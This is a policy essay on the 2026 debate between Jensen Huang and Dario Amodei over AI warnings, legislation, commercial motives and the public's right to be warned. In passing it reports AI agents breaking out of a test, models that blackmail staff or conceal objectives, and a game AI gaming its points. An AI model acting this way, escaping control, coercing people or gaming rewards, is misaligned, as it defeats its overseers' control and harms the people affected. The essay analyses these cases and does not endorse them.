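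Huang reasoned that market forces already make companies hold a product back until customers will accept it. This works fairly well when the customer suffers from the defect. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, before there was anything to sell, and the victim was another company. Liability law can deal with such cases afterwards if the developer can pay for the damage, but few developers could pay if a swarm caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

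### The White House lunch and what followed

The two men met again on 29 September, at a White House lunch for technology executives. Huang and others questioned Amodei about his public warnings, and he replied that it was important to be honest, according to a Wall Street Journal account from people familiar with the exchange, relayed in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White House* (Stan, 2026). They had just agreed to sign a statement of principles on AI safety that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had drafted and that Huang had helped persuade the AI labs to support.

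That day Trump also made "super intelligence" the executive branch's preferred term for AI, a change Huang had championed. The term was an odd choice for Huang, given his worry about frightening the public, because many of the people who give the direst warnings also use it.

The Washington Examiner reported on 4 October that Trump had announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton. In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

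The episode is a good test of Huang's fear, because the heads of three frontier developers asked for a slowdown within a single day, soon after a serious incident. If alarm easily pushed officials into excessive rules, it should have done so then, but nearly three months later the federal government had not imposed a slowdown. Congress works slowly, though, and a law prompted by September's warnings might not pass until 2027.

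The episode also shows how much access the reassuring side had to the president. Trump phoned Huang in front of an audience, and the two held similar views on regulation. Huang's reassurance may have helped prevent a mistake if he is right about the risk, or caused the kind of policy distortion that people usually blame on doomers if he is wrong. But Trump's allies had already tried in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, so Huang may have been telling Trump what Trump already believed.

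Some outsiders think officials have not been warned enough. Before September, Anthropic had said in a report on self-improving AI that slowing development "would likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* judged that the company was right to warn but had understated both the risks and the difficulty of controlling the technology.

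### What the warners asked for

Amodei's requests have become stricter over time. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests. Amodei's June essay goes further and takes the US Federal Aviation Administration as its model. It proposes that:

- a qualified outside body test every model above a certain computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three;
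- the government be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails;
- developers protect their models from theft and promptly report serious incidents.

He wanted the blocking power limited to those four dangers and protected against political favouritism. He thought stricter measures might become necessary but wrote, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves."

In September he proposed three further steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and called on governments to require it of other frontier developers.

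In November, Amodei (2026) turned these ideas into principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The principles include a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own development entirely. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

Amodei's requests became stricter as new evidence appeared. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview two months before the June essay, and the Hugging Face break-in came to light between June and September. A critic could still see this as a campaign in which Amodei asks for more whenever he gets a hearing. That argument would be stronger if his requests became stricter without new incidents.

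Dave Karpf, who has long analysed technology executives' manifestos, thinks the proposals are too weak. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies in his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. This is a strong objection to Anthropic's voluntary arrangement, under which an evaluator can report a problem but cannot make the company stop. It is weaker against the November proposals, which would require evaluators by law.

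The June essay's proposals about jobs are more likely to distort policy than those about testing. Amodei suggests wage insurance, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs and, if the demand for labour falls permanently, long-term income support. He says governments should readily accept the cost and inefficiency of such measures. Testing a model for hacking skill makes sense even if no disaster follows, because the skill is real. But tax incentives are wasted on firms that would have kept their workers anyway, and so far there is little sign that AI has raised unemployment. His proposal that governments collect better data on job losses carries much less risk, and would show whether they need the other measures.

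### Did they ask for relief from existing law?

Huang told Klein in September that AI companies should not seek exemptions from antitrust or product liability law. The two need separate answers.

He was largely right about antitrust. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support". *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". But a broad exemption could do harm even if everyone asking for it was sincere and no company wanted to shut out rivals. Companies that may discuss how fast to develop models could easily end up discussing prices or which customers to serve.

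Congress could avoid much of this problem by setting the limit itself. Companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another, so they would not need an exemption. Amodei's November principles suggest a similar approach.

Amodei's published proposals do not support the charge about product liability. Neither his June list nor his three September steps include any relief from it, and in November he rejected the idea outright. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI regulation "should not weaken" existing tort liability, the law that lets injured people sue, and that obeying new AI rules should not protect a company from such claims. He also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. Huang spoke two months before the November essay, so he could not have known about it, and Amodei may have been answering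 critics like him. Other executives may have privately asked for more than Amodei did.

Amodei wants lighter regulation in medicine. He proposes that drug regulators accept AI simulations in place of some experiments once the simulations work, and that they approve very effective treatments faster. This would help companies that use AI to develop drugs, and indirectly the companies that sell them the AI, but it would not exempt AI developers from any rule about their own models.

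### What became law by December 2026

The United States still has no general AI law like the European Union's AI Act. The table shows where the main measures stood.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency acts in California, New York and Illinois | Developers disclose safety procedures and report serious incidents | Passed in 2025 and early 2026 |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Sets up a clearinghouse for repairing flaws found by frontier models | Signed |
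| White House accord | States principles on AI safety | Voluntary |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security | Promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Voluntary |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut their systems down, and the government could order it | Proposed |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill | Pauses superintelligence until federal safety rules are ready | Proposed |
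| FRONTIER Act | Creates a federal regulator but no binding safety standards | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before an advanced model is released | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft |

*黄仁勋：AI安全无需新立法，市场力量已足够* (鲍, 2026), a report from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the executive order and the bills before Congress in mid-September. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the last three proposals in the table. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

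Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call on 9 November. The Next Web reported that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. A pledge to test "where appropriate" lets each company decide when to test, so it will probably change little at a company that would not otherwise have tested.

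The binding rules are therefore modest. State transparency laws would make sense even to someone who thinks catastrophe very unlikely, because they mostly require companies to write down and publish what careful developers already do. Measures that make sense only if the danger is high, such as Sanders's pause, have not passed. On this record, fear has not yet led the United States to pass an excessive AI law. Whether it has too few rules depends on the size of the risk, but the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's own incidents make opposition to any new laws harder to defend than it was in 2023.

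### Warnings, incidents and elections

Amodei probably does not deserve all the credit or blame for this activity, because warnings alone have a poor record of getting Congress to act. In 2023 Altman asked senators to create a licensing system for AI, and hundreds of experts signed the Statement on AI Risk. More than three years later, Congress has not passed a law to control the risks of frontier models.

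The state laws are the strongest evidence that warnings influence policy. California and New York passed theirs before the break-ins of 2026, when legislators had fewer incidents to point to, and Amodei says Anthropic helped to pass all three state laws. If so, warnings combined with lobbying produced some of the mildest rules in the table.

Federal officials seem to have responded more to what AI could demonstrably do than to warnings about it. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a letter in which 32 House members from both parties urged the national cyber director to act immediately on models like Claude Mythos Preview, which find software flaws faster than anyone can repair them. Anthropic's announcement of that model was itself a capability warning, so the effects of the warning and the capability cannot be completely separated. But the British government's testers confirmed much of what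 Anthropic had said, and a warning that officials can check is less likely to mislead them.

The AI Kill Switch Act likewise seems to be a response to the summer's incidents more than to any speech. After agents broke out of a test, its sponsors want developers to be able to stop a system that is escaping control. Bills also take time to draft, and this one was already before Congress within days of Amodei's essay.

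Amodei may have had more influence on what later bills contain. The SAFE AI Act would put evaluators inside companies and let the government limit the growth of capabilities. Both ideas resemble his September proposals, but the drafters could have taken them from banking or from other safety campaigners, as he did. The draft also goes further than he did on liability, which matters to Huang. It would make developers liable to third parties for what their models do unintentionally, rather than exempting them.

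Politicians also had to consider voters before the November midterms. In the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, majorities of both parties said AI was developing too fast. Trump announced his task force a month before the vote and restated his opposition to robust regulation about two weeks after it. That timing suggests that the election softened his tone, although a handful of remarks is weak evidence. In his June essay, Amodei credits a "remarkable public backlash" with making policymakers more open to action. Warnings may have contributed to that backlash, but Americans were about as concerned in 2026 as in 2023, so warnings do not easily explain why Congress became so much busier.

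A reasonable reading is that incidents and demonstrated abilities put AI on the federal agenda, elections made it harder to ignore, and the people issuing warnings supplied some of the proposals. Researchers could test this by comparing the date legislators began drafting each bill with the dates of the incidents and speeches.

### A race with China

Alarm could also distort policy in the opposite direction. An official who hears that AI will be as important as nuclear weapons may conclude that the country should slow down, or that it must get there first. Amodei gives officials reason to think both. In the China section of *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares AI to nuclear weapons, "but potentially even more so", and says a nation three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to tighten export controls on chips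 to preserve their lead, partly so that they have time to be careful. A hurried reader could easily remember the military comparison and forget that the lead is partly meant to allow caution.

Officials do talk about a race. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, says that denying adversaries access to advanced computing power is "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in June 2026, the witness David Feith praised the administration for recognising that "America must win the AI race with China", and added that Mythos had underscored both the risks and the opportunities of frontier AI (Feith 2026).

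Feith's testimony shows how a model that Anthropic presented as a danger can be used to argue for competition, but it does not show that warnings created the race. The administration published its plan in July 2025, nine months before Anthropic announced Mythos, and governments have military and economic reasons to want better AI than their rivals. Executives can also encourage a race without sounding alarmed. Huang's case for calm relies on the fear that other countries will adopt AI faster.

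This question matters most for export controls. The Foundation for American Innovation says the Senate's defence bill reportedly includes new controls, and it urges Congress to keep them. Amodei supports several export-control bills and Huang sells chips, so neither is a neutral judge. But the administration's stated reasons for controls do not depend on warnings about extinction.

In September, when the warnings were loudest, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. A hotline is a small measure, and the two governments may have had other reasons for it, but such cooperation is hard to reconcile with the idea that alarm leads only to rivalry.

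### Secrecy

Governments may respond to alarming research by trying to hide it. In early December 2026, Digg relayed a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, except for work by a small team cooperating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. In a joint statement on 5 December, they announced no pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

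Some secrecy is sensible, because publishing a weakness before anyone can repair it helps attackers. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser accepts the need for careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, since discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a long pause would leave defenders unaware of weaknesses that a rival might find anyway.

Public alarm probably had little to do with the agency's request, which followed private disclosures of specific findings. An intelligence agency would want to control those even if every chief executive spoke as calmly as Huang recommends.

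## Whether companies warn for commercial gain

Officials and the public learn much of what they know about frontier AI from people who profit from it. Huang said in September that those who predict catastrophe "must be doing it for ulterior reasons". Some critics accuse companies of doom marketing, advertising a product's power by calling it dangerous. Others suspect regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Still others think the companies mainly want to look responsible.

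Critics often make all three charges at once, but each describes a different way of making money and should be tested separately. Evidence supports a charge only if a sincere company would have behaved differently. A sincere company might also sell its models, ask for regulation and enjoy a good reputation, so none of these facts is strong evidence that a company warns for commercial gain.

| Charge | How the company gains | What it predicts that sincerity does not |
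|---|---|---|
| Doom marketing | Customers or investors pay more for a powerful product | Warnings dwell on abilities that buyers want and cluster around launches |
| Regulatory capture | Rivals struggle to comply with the rules | The company backs rules that burden rivals more than itself |
| Reputation | Customers, recruits and officials prefer a careful company | The company makes cheap, visible gestures and resists outside checks |

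### Danger as an advertisement

The claim that companies use warnings as marketing is most plausible when the dangerous ability is also the one being sold, as with a model that finds flaws in software. Amodei's jobs forecast could work the same way, because Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and an employer who hears that AI may replace half of entry-level office workers may think of the savings.

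Other warnings are poor advertising for a company's products. No business wants an assistant that blackmails its staff or conceals its objectives, yet Anthropic has publicised both behaviours.

The timing of some warnings looks suspicious, but frontier developers launch models so often that many warnings will fall near a launch by chance. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos, on a Wednesday in June (The News International, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics*). The next day, ABC News published an interview in which Amodei asked for government intervention (Leath, 2026, *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI*). If a company launches six models a year, evenly spaced, about a quarter of all days are within a week of a launch. Critics would need to show that warnings fall near launches more often than chance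 predicts.

Academic critics make the broader charge that talk of existential risk inflates the value of the whole industry. Gebru, for example, distrusts people who switch from praising AI's potential to warning of its dangers. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that such talk caused the investment boom. They add that many warnings, such as the warning that a language model could help somebody make a biological weapon, do not portray AI as an all-powerful machine. They also point out that academics and others without a company to promote signed the 2023 statement. A marketing motive cannot explain why those people signed, though it might still explain why some chief executives did.

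Amodei answered the charge in June, in an interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang. In the transcript, *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), he says his message is "definitely not 'doom is coming'". He complains that people clip three seconds from interviews in which he also discusses remedies, such as a tax on AI use. This is a decent reply to the charge of scaremongering, but it doesn't rule out a commercial motive, since a salesman could also describe a danger and then offer a remedy. He gives more relevant evidence when he says that withholding Mythos Preview hurt Anthropic commercially.

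It is unclear whether warning about danger helps a company sell its products. Gioino (2026) treats the constant talk of a safety problem by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as a marketing mistake. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report that the company would list public antipathy as a key risk to its business. Amodei does not think warnings are the main cause of that antipathy. In an August post that Willison (2026) quotes, he calls it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that goes back decades, and doubts that a "glitzy marketing campaign" would help.

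Both sides may be partly right, since the same warning could attract corporate security departments and repel the public. Doom marketing could then be profitable for a business like Anthropic, at least until public hostility influenced legislators.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's share offering was a better test than any interview of whether the company warns about AI for commercial gain, because a company that profits by sounding dangerous should sound most dangerous to prospective investors.

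Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, assumed the opposite. In a letter to Amodei on 5 October 2026, he asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while "warning those same Americans that your product could ultimately lead to their extinction". *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that the letter cited Coxon and Hubinger, as well as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Moreno wrote that investors were discussing a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, about 42 times Anthropic's revenue. He also complained that the warnings did not tell Americans how AI could defend them against the threats.

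Moreno's complaint about defences is fair to some of the interviews, though less so to Amodei's essays. But in asking his main question, he assumes that talk of extinction would put investors off, which counts against the idea that such warnings are marketing. The answer to his question is that securities law requires a company to tell buyers about serious risks, and concealing a danger that its own staff believe in would be worse than mentioning it. Moreno wanted Amodei to talk up national security instead, which would be closer to marketing than Amodei's warnings were.

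Anthropic published its prospectus three weeks later. In it, the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admits that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a disaster (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages, or 28% (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). In SpaceX's prospectus, they filled 38 of more than 250 pages, or at most about 15%. But length is weak evidence of sincerity, because lawyers list every risk they can think of to protect a company from lawsuits.

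The tone of Anthropic's S-1 is more informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely and wants stronger safeguards, reviewed the filing in detail in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot", so that Anthropic sounds as much as possible like a normal company. If he is right, this is evidence against the doom marketing explanation, because Anthropic was quieter about the danger when it was asking for the most money.

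That result is also awkward for Anthropic. Before the filing, The State of AI, an industry website, had pointed out that a company could talk about risk without consequences until it had to repeat the claims under legal liability. The difference in tone may be due to cautious lawyers. But Amodei says developers have a duty to be honest about what is coming, and people buying the shares needed that honesty as much as television viewers did.

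### Sacks, Clark and the startups

The best-known accusation of regulatory capture followed a speech by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the frightening shapes are real creatures. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" and said he was "deeply afraid". One reason was that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed more signs of being aware of its own situation than earlier models. Another was a 2016 experiment in which an AI steering a boat in a video game kept crashing and catching fire to collect points instead of finishing the race.

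David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was harming startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Sacks's argument is most persuasive about fixed costs. Suppose a testing rule costs every developer $50 million a year. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend a tenth of it on compliance. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, so at that rate it would spend about 0.1%. Anthropic could sincerely fear AI and still benefit from such a rule's effect on its competitors. Sacks could also cite Clark's speech, in which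 Clark said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things" and that he wanted to tell far more people about Anthropic's worries.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. This does not answer the charge, since a company can agree with the White House on most things and still want rules that hurt its rivals. The speech is a better defence, because in it Clark urged the public to force AI companies to share data on employment, child safety and misaligned systems, and a duty to publish data keeps few competitors out of a market.

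California's transparency law, SB 53, also doesn't fit the charge well. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it largely spares the startups that Sacks wanted to protect. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic was the only major lab to support the law. If it protected large developers from small ones, the other large developers would probably have supported it too. Anthropic may still have had a narrower commercial motive, because it already published much of what the law requires and its large rivals would bear the cost of catching up.

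Nearly everyone in the dispute had a stake in it. The investor Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", disclosed that his firm had invested in the company. Musk, who endorsed Sacks's view, runs a company that competes with Anthropic.

The charge became harder to dismiss in 2026, when Anthropic took the lead. Amodei told Chang that it was "very far ahead right now on model quality", and the leader has the most to gain from a slowdown that keeps every company in its current position. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) argued in July that Amodei's doomsday fears "conveniently crush his competition". A month later, Fortune (2026) reported that the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei say Anthropic might one day be "the only private company in the world". A year earlier, according to Fortune (2025), Amodei had vehemently denied wanting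 to control the industry.

Whether a slowdown would favour Anthropic depends on its design. In November Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. If the wait applied only to models beyond the frontier, it would hold back whichever company was ahead. If every company had to wait after each of its own advances, their order would stay roughly the same. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI. Amodei wants the law to limit that same process, which looks hypocritical, but the law would also restrict something Anthropic badly wants to do.

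Amodei's August proposal for a regulator like FINRA deserves more suspicion. American stockbrokers regulate themselves through FINRA, under government supervision. The largest firms tend to have the most influence over an organisation that their industry pays for.

### What caution has cost Anthropic

Looking responsible is good for business, as Amodei acknowledges. He told Chang that business customers "care a lot about trust". In his November essay, he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Wanting a good reputation can therefore make a company behave better, as long as outsiders can tell real caution from a display of it.

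One way to tell sincere warnings from commercially motivated ones is to look at what the company gives up. Anthropic has given up several things, but few of them because of its warnings.

Anthropic's most public dispute is with the Pentagon. The company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Ma (2026) describes Amodei defending these "red lines" while insisting that the company was patriotic. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan's article on the prospectus, a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated in violation of the First Amendment. A divided appeals panel upheld the designation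 in September.

According to the first ruling, Anthropic did suffer for its speech. But the dispute was about what customers may do with Claude. A company that had never mentioned extinction could have set the same limits and been treated the same way.

Amodei told Chang that cutting off access to Claude in China had cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars, then a significant share of its revenue. But that was a national security decision. Withholding Mythos Preview is a better example of a sacrifice connected with a warning, since Anthropic was acting on what it had told the public. Only Anthropic can estimate the sales it lost by doing so, however, and its revenue still grew 14-fold in the second quarter.

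The harm to Anthropic most clearly connected with its public statements is political. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the prospectus on the risk of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over the company's safety positions. Sacks's attack and Moreno's letter are examples of such a backlash, though neither is known to have lost Anthropic a sale. In 2025, Sacks denied targeting the company and pointed out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use.

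Caution can even benefit a company financially. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models and was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety work. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

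One morning's trading shows little about what investors think of safety. The shares had been on the market for less than a month. After a weekend of rumours about a breakthrough in defeating encryption, buyers may have been relieved that no incident had caused the delay. Anthropic may still lose some of its lead because of the delay, but so far it is hard to call it a sacrifice by the shareholders.

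### Huang's interest in calm

Nvidia's sales depend on rapid growth in AI spending, and a slowdown that delayed new models would probably delay chip orders. Anthropic alone has committed roughly $800 billion to computing, by Mowshowitz's count, though part of that will go to Google and Amazon, which design their own chips. Nvidia also wants to sell chips to China. Amodei has called allowing such exports "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", a remark the journalist Derek Thompson quoted to Clark in an interview. Export controls would reduce Nvidia's sales and hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals, so Nvidia's and Amodei's positions on exports each suit their own company.

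If Huang were reassuring people only for profit, he would play down the dangers that threaten Nvidia's sales and acknowledge those that Nvidia sells products to address. His September remarks about cybersecurity, followed by the launch of Nvidia's safety platform, partly fit this pattern.

But Huang has also said things that could cost him money. He told Klein that labs unable to contain their experiments should shut down, and he was talking about his own customers. He also has no obvious financial reason to attack Anthropic, since Chang named Nvidia among its biggest backers. Amodei takes a similar risk when he argues for export controls. He told Chang he was sure the chip makers, who supply and finance his company, wished he would stop.

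### How much a motive matters

A commercial motive gives a company a reason to make a claim whether or not the claim is true, but it does not make the claim false. A garage, for example, earns money by finding faults in cars, and some of those cars are faulty.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and then hears a warning. A disinterested tester might warn 80% of the time if the model is dangerous and 10% if it is not, so a warning from the tester should raise the listener's estimate to 47%. A company that profits from alarm might warn 95% of the time if the model is dangerous and 70% if it is not, so its warning should raise the estimate only to 13%.

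The profit motive makes the warning almost worthless as evidence, but it is no reason for the listener to lower their estimate below the original 10%. Huang's suspicions about Anthropic therefore cannot support his claim that the risk is zero. Reassurance from a company that profits from calm is weak evidence for the same reason.

These numbers apply only if listeners must rely on the speaker's word. Motive matters much less when they can check the evidence, as British government testers did with many of Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview. It matters most for vague forecasts based on what an executive has seen inside the company.

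American courts have a useful rule for statements that nobody can check. Judges normally exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception for a statement against interest, which is one so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. The exception applies only if the original speaker is unavailable.

By that standard, some of the most credible warnings came from Anthropic's own staff in the weeks before the share offering, when anyone who owned shares in the company had an obvious reason to keep quiet. Hubinger said "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", though he thought the risk from current models was low. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising advanced AI, said in a personal capacity that developers believed their technology "could cause human extinction". City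 AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that he named commercial pressure as one reason developers continued anyway.

People have interests other than money, and a researcher may care more about the respect of colleagues who share the same fears. Sincere people can also be wrong. Hinton had no obvious financial reason to tell students to avoid radiology, but his forecast still failed. A statement against the speaker's own interest is good evidence that the speaker believes it. That answers Huang's remark about ulterior reasons, but not his claim that the fears are unscientific.

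### Evaluators inside the companies

Independent evaluators can make the speaker's motives matter less. An evaluator with access similar to an employee's could see a model's test results before the company decides which ones to publicise. They could find that a warning was exaggerated, or that the company had kept quiet about something worse. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators and that the White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry.

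A company that only wanted to look responsible would have little reason to let in outside evaluators who might contradict it, unless it could control what they said. Outside evaluation is therefore much weaker evidence that a company is sincere if the company chooses the evaluators, pays them or can veto their reports.

Evaluators can do little to check forecasts of harm, such as Amodei's about office jobs, but they could test some reassurances. To test Nvidia's claim about its safety platform and the Hugging Face break-in, for example, they could put capable agents inside the platform and see whether any escape.

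## The argument that developers must warn the public

Outside evaluators can check only what developers show them, so the public still depends on developers to disclose what they have found. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, an interview broadcast on 13 September 2026, Amodei charged that "for too long the industry lied" about AI's risks. In the CBS News clip *Anthropic CEO calls for competitors to agree to "third-party evaluators"*, he asked rival companies to accept outside evaluators too.

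The case for warning the public doesn't depend on accusing developers of lying, which is a more serious charge than keeping quiet. A company lies only if it says something it believes is false, and people who offer reassurance about AI often seem to believe it. But silence and sincere overconfidence can leave people just as badly informed as lies can.

Amodei and others who share his view argue roughly as follows:

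1. Developers learn about the dangers of their systems before anyone else does.
2. People who will bear a risk are entitled to know about it.
3. Early notice gives people time to prepare.
4. If developers conceal a danger and the public finds out, people stop trusting them.
5. Developers should therefore tell the public about dangers as they find them, even if the news is frightening.

### What developers know before others

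In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued for the first premise in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies had "substantial non-public information" about their systems' abilities and risks, and only weak obligations to share it with governments. A few weeks earlier, Vox had reported that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms, and OpenAI dropped them.

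Developers still know much that outsiders don't. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Her sources are anonymous, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years.

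The premise is much weaker for forecasts of harm. A developer can find out months before its customers that a model writes good software, but it has no similar advantage in predicting how many programmers those customers will then employ. Hinton understood image recognition better than almost anyone and still misjudged its effect on radiology. Developers can also be surprised by their own technology. According to the title of a CBS News clip from September, Amodei said he had not appreciated how fast AI would progress. The argument therefore supports a duty to report what developers find in testing, and a weaker duty to share their guesses about the economy.

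### Consent and time to prepare

The second premise resembles the rule that a surgeon must tell a patient about an operation's serious risks so that the patient can refuse it. Nobody can refuse to live in a world with advanced AI, so the public can act on a warning only by voting, campaigning or choosing what to buy. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, reports Amodei's view that the heads of a few technology companies should make fewer of the decisions about AI's future. If Amodei is right, other people need to know enough to make more of them.

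Huang could accept all of this and reply that people are entitled to facts, not to an executive's fears. That is reasonable up to a point. But when the evidence is uncertain, people are entitled to know that too, just as a patient is entitled to hear about surgical risks that science has not settled.

Amodei relies most on the third premise. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he described his company's efforts to predict AI's harms as well as its benefits, so that society would be ready for them. In his June essay, he treats Claude Mythos Preview as an early warning of risks beyond hacking. He believes that biological risks may soon follow and that governments must start now because they have a "slow and rickety policy apparatus".

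A warning is useful only if the people who receive it can act in time. The Mythos Preview announcement gave maintainers a head start, but they had too few programmers, and seven months later they had fixed only about 4% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

### Do people panic when warned?

Officials often withhold bad news because they expect panic. Sociologists have studied behaviour in disasters since the 1950s, and most think the danger of panic is exaggerated. Enrico Quarantelli, who helped found the field, used "panic" to mean flight in which people think only of saving themselves. He and his colleagues at the Disaster Research Center, now at the University of Delaware, rarely found this kind of flight in floods, earthquakes, tornadoes or explosions.

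Nobody can give a single rate of panic, because researchers define it differently and study different events. Two well-documented attacks give some idea of how unusual it is:

- Blake and colleagues (2004) examined published accounts by survivors of the attack on the World Trade Center and found classic panic or irrational behaviour in one of 124 cases, or 0.8%.
- Drury, Cocking and Reicher (2009) studied accounts from more than 90 survivors of the 2005 London bombings. Selfish behaviour was rare and people often helped strangers, although many thought they were about to die.

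Survivors of many kinds of disaster describe people staying calm, though they may prefer to remember themselves that way, and those who died cannot give their accounts. Researchers who study evacuations usually worry about delay rather than panic, because people who hear a warning spend too long looking for confirmation before they leave.

Surveys by Dennis Wenger and colleagues in the 1970s and 1980s found that most Americans and many emergency officials expected people to panic in disasters. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), the sociologists Lee Clarke and Caron Chess argue that leaders' fear of public panic can do damage, for instance by leading them to withhold information people need.

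This research is of limited use for understanding warnings about AI, because AI differs from a flood or a fire. People can see a fire and leave the building, and the fire eventually ends, whereas experts disagree about the dangers of AI, which may last for decades and which people can't escape by leaving. Huang also fears that people will quietly avoid useful tools and careers, not that they will stampede, and studies of evacuations provide little evidence about that kind of avoidance.

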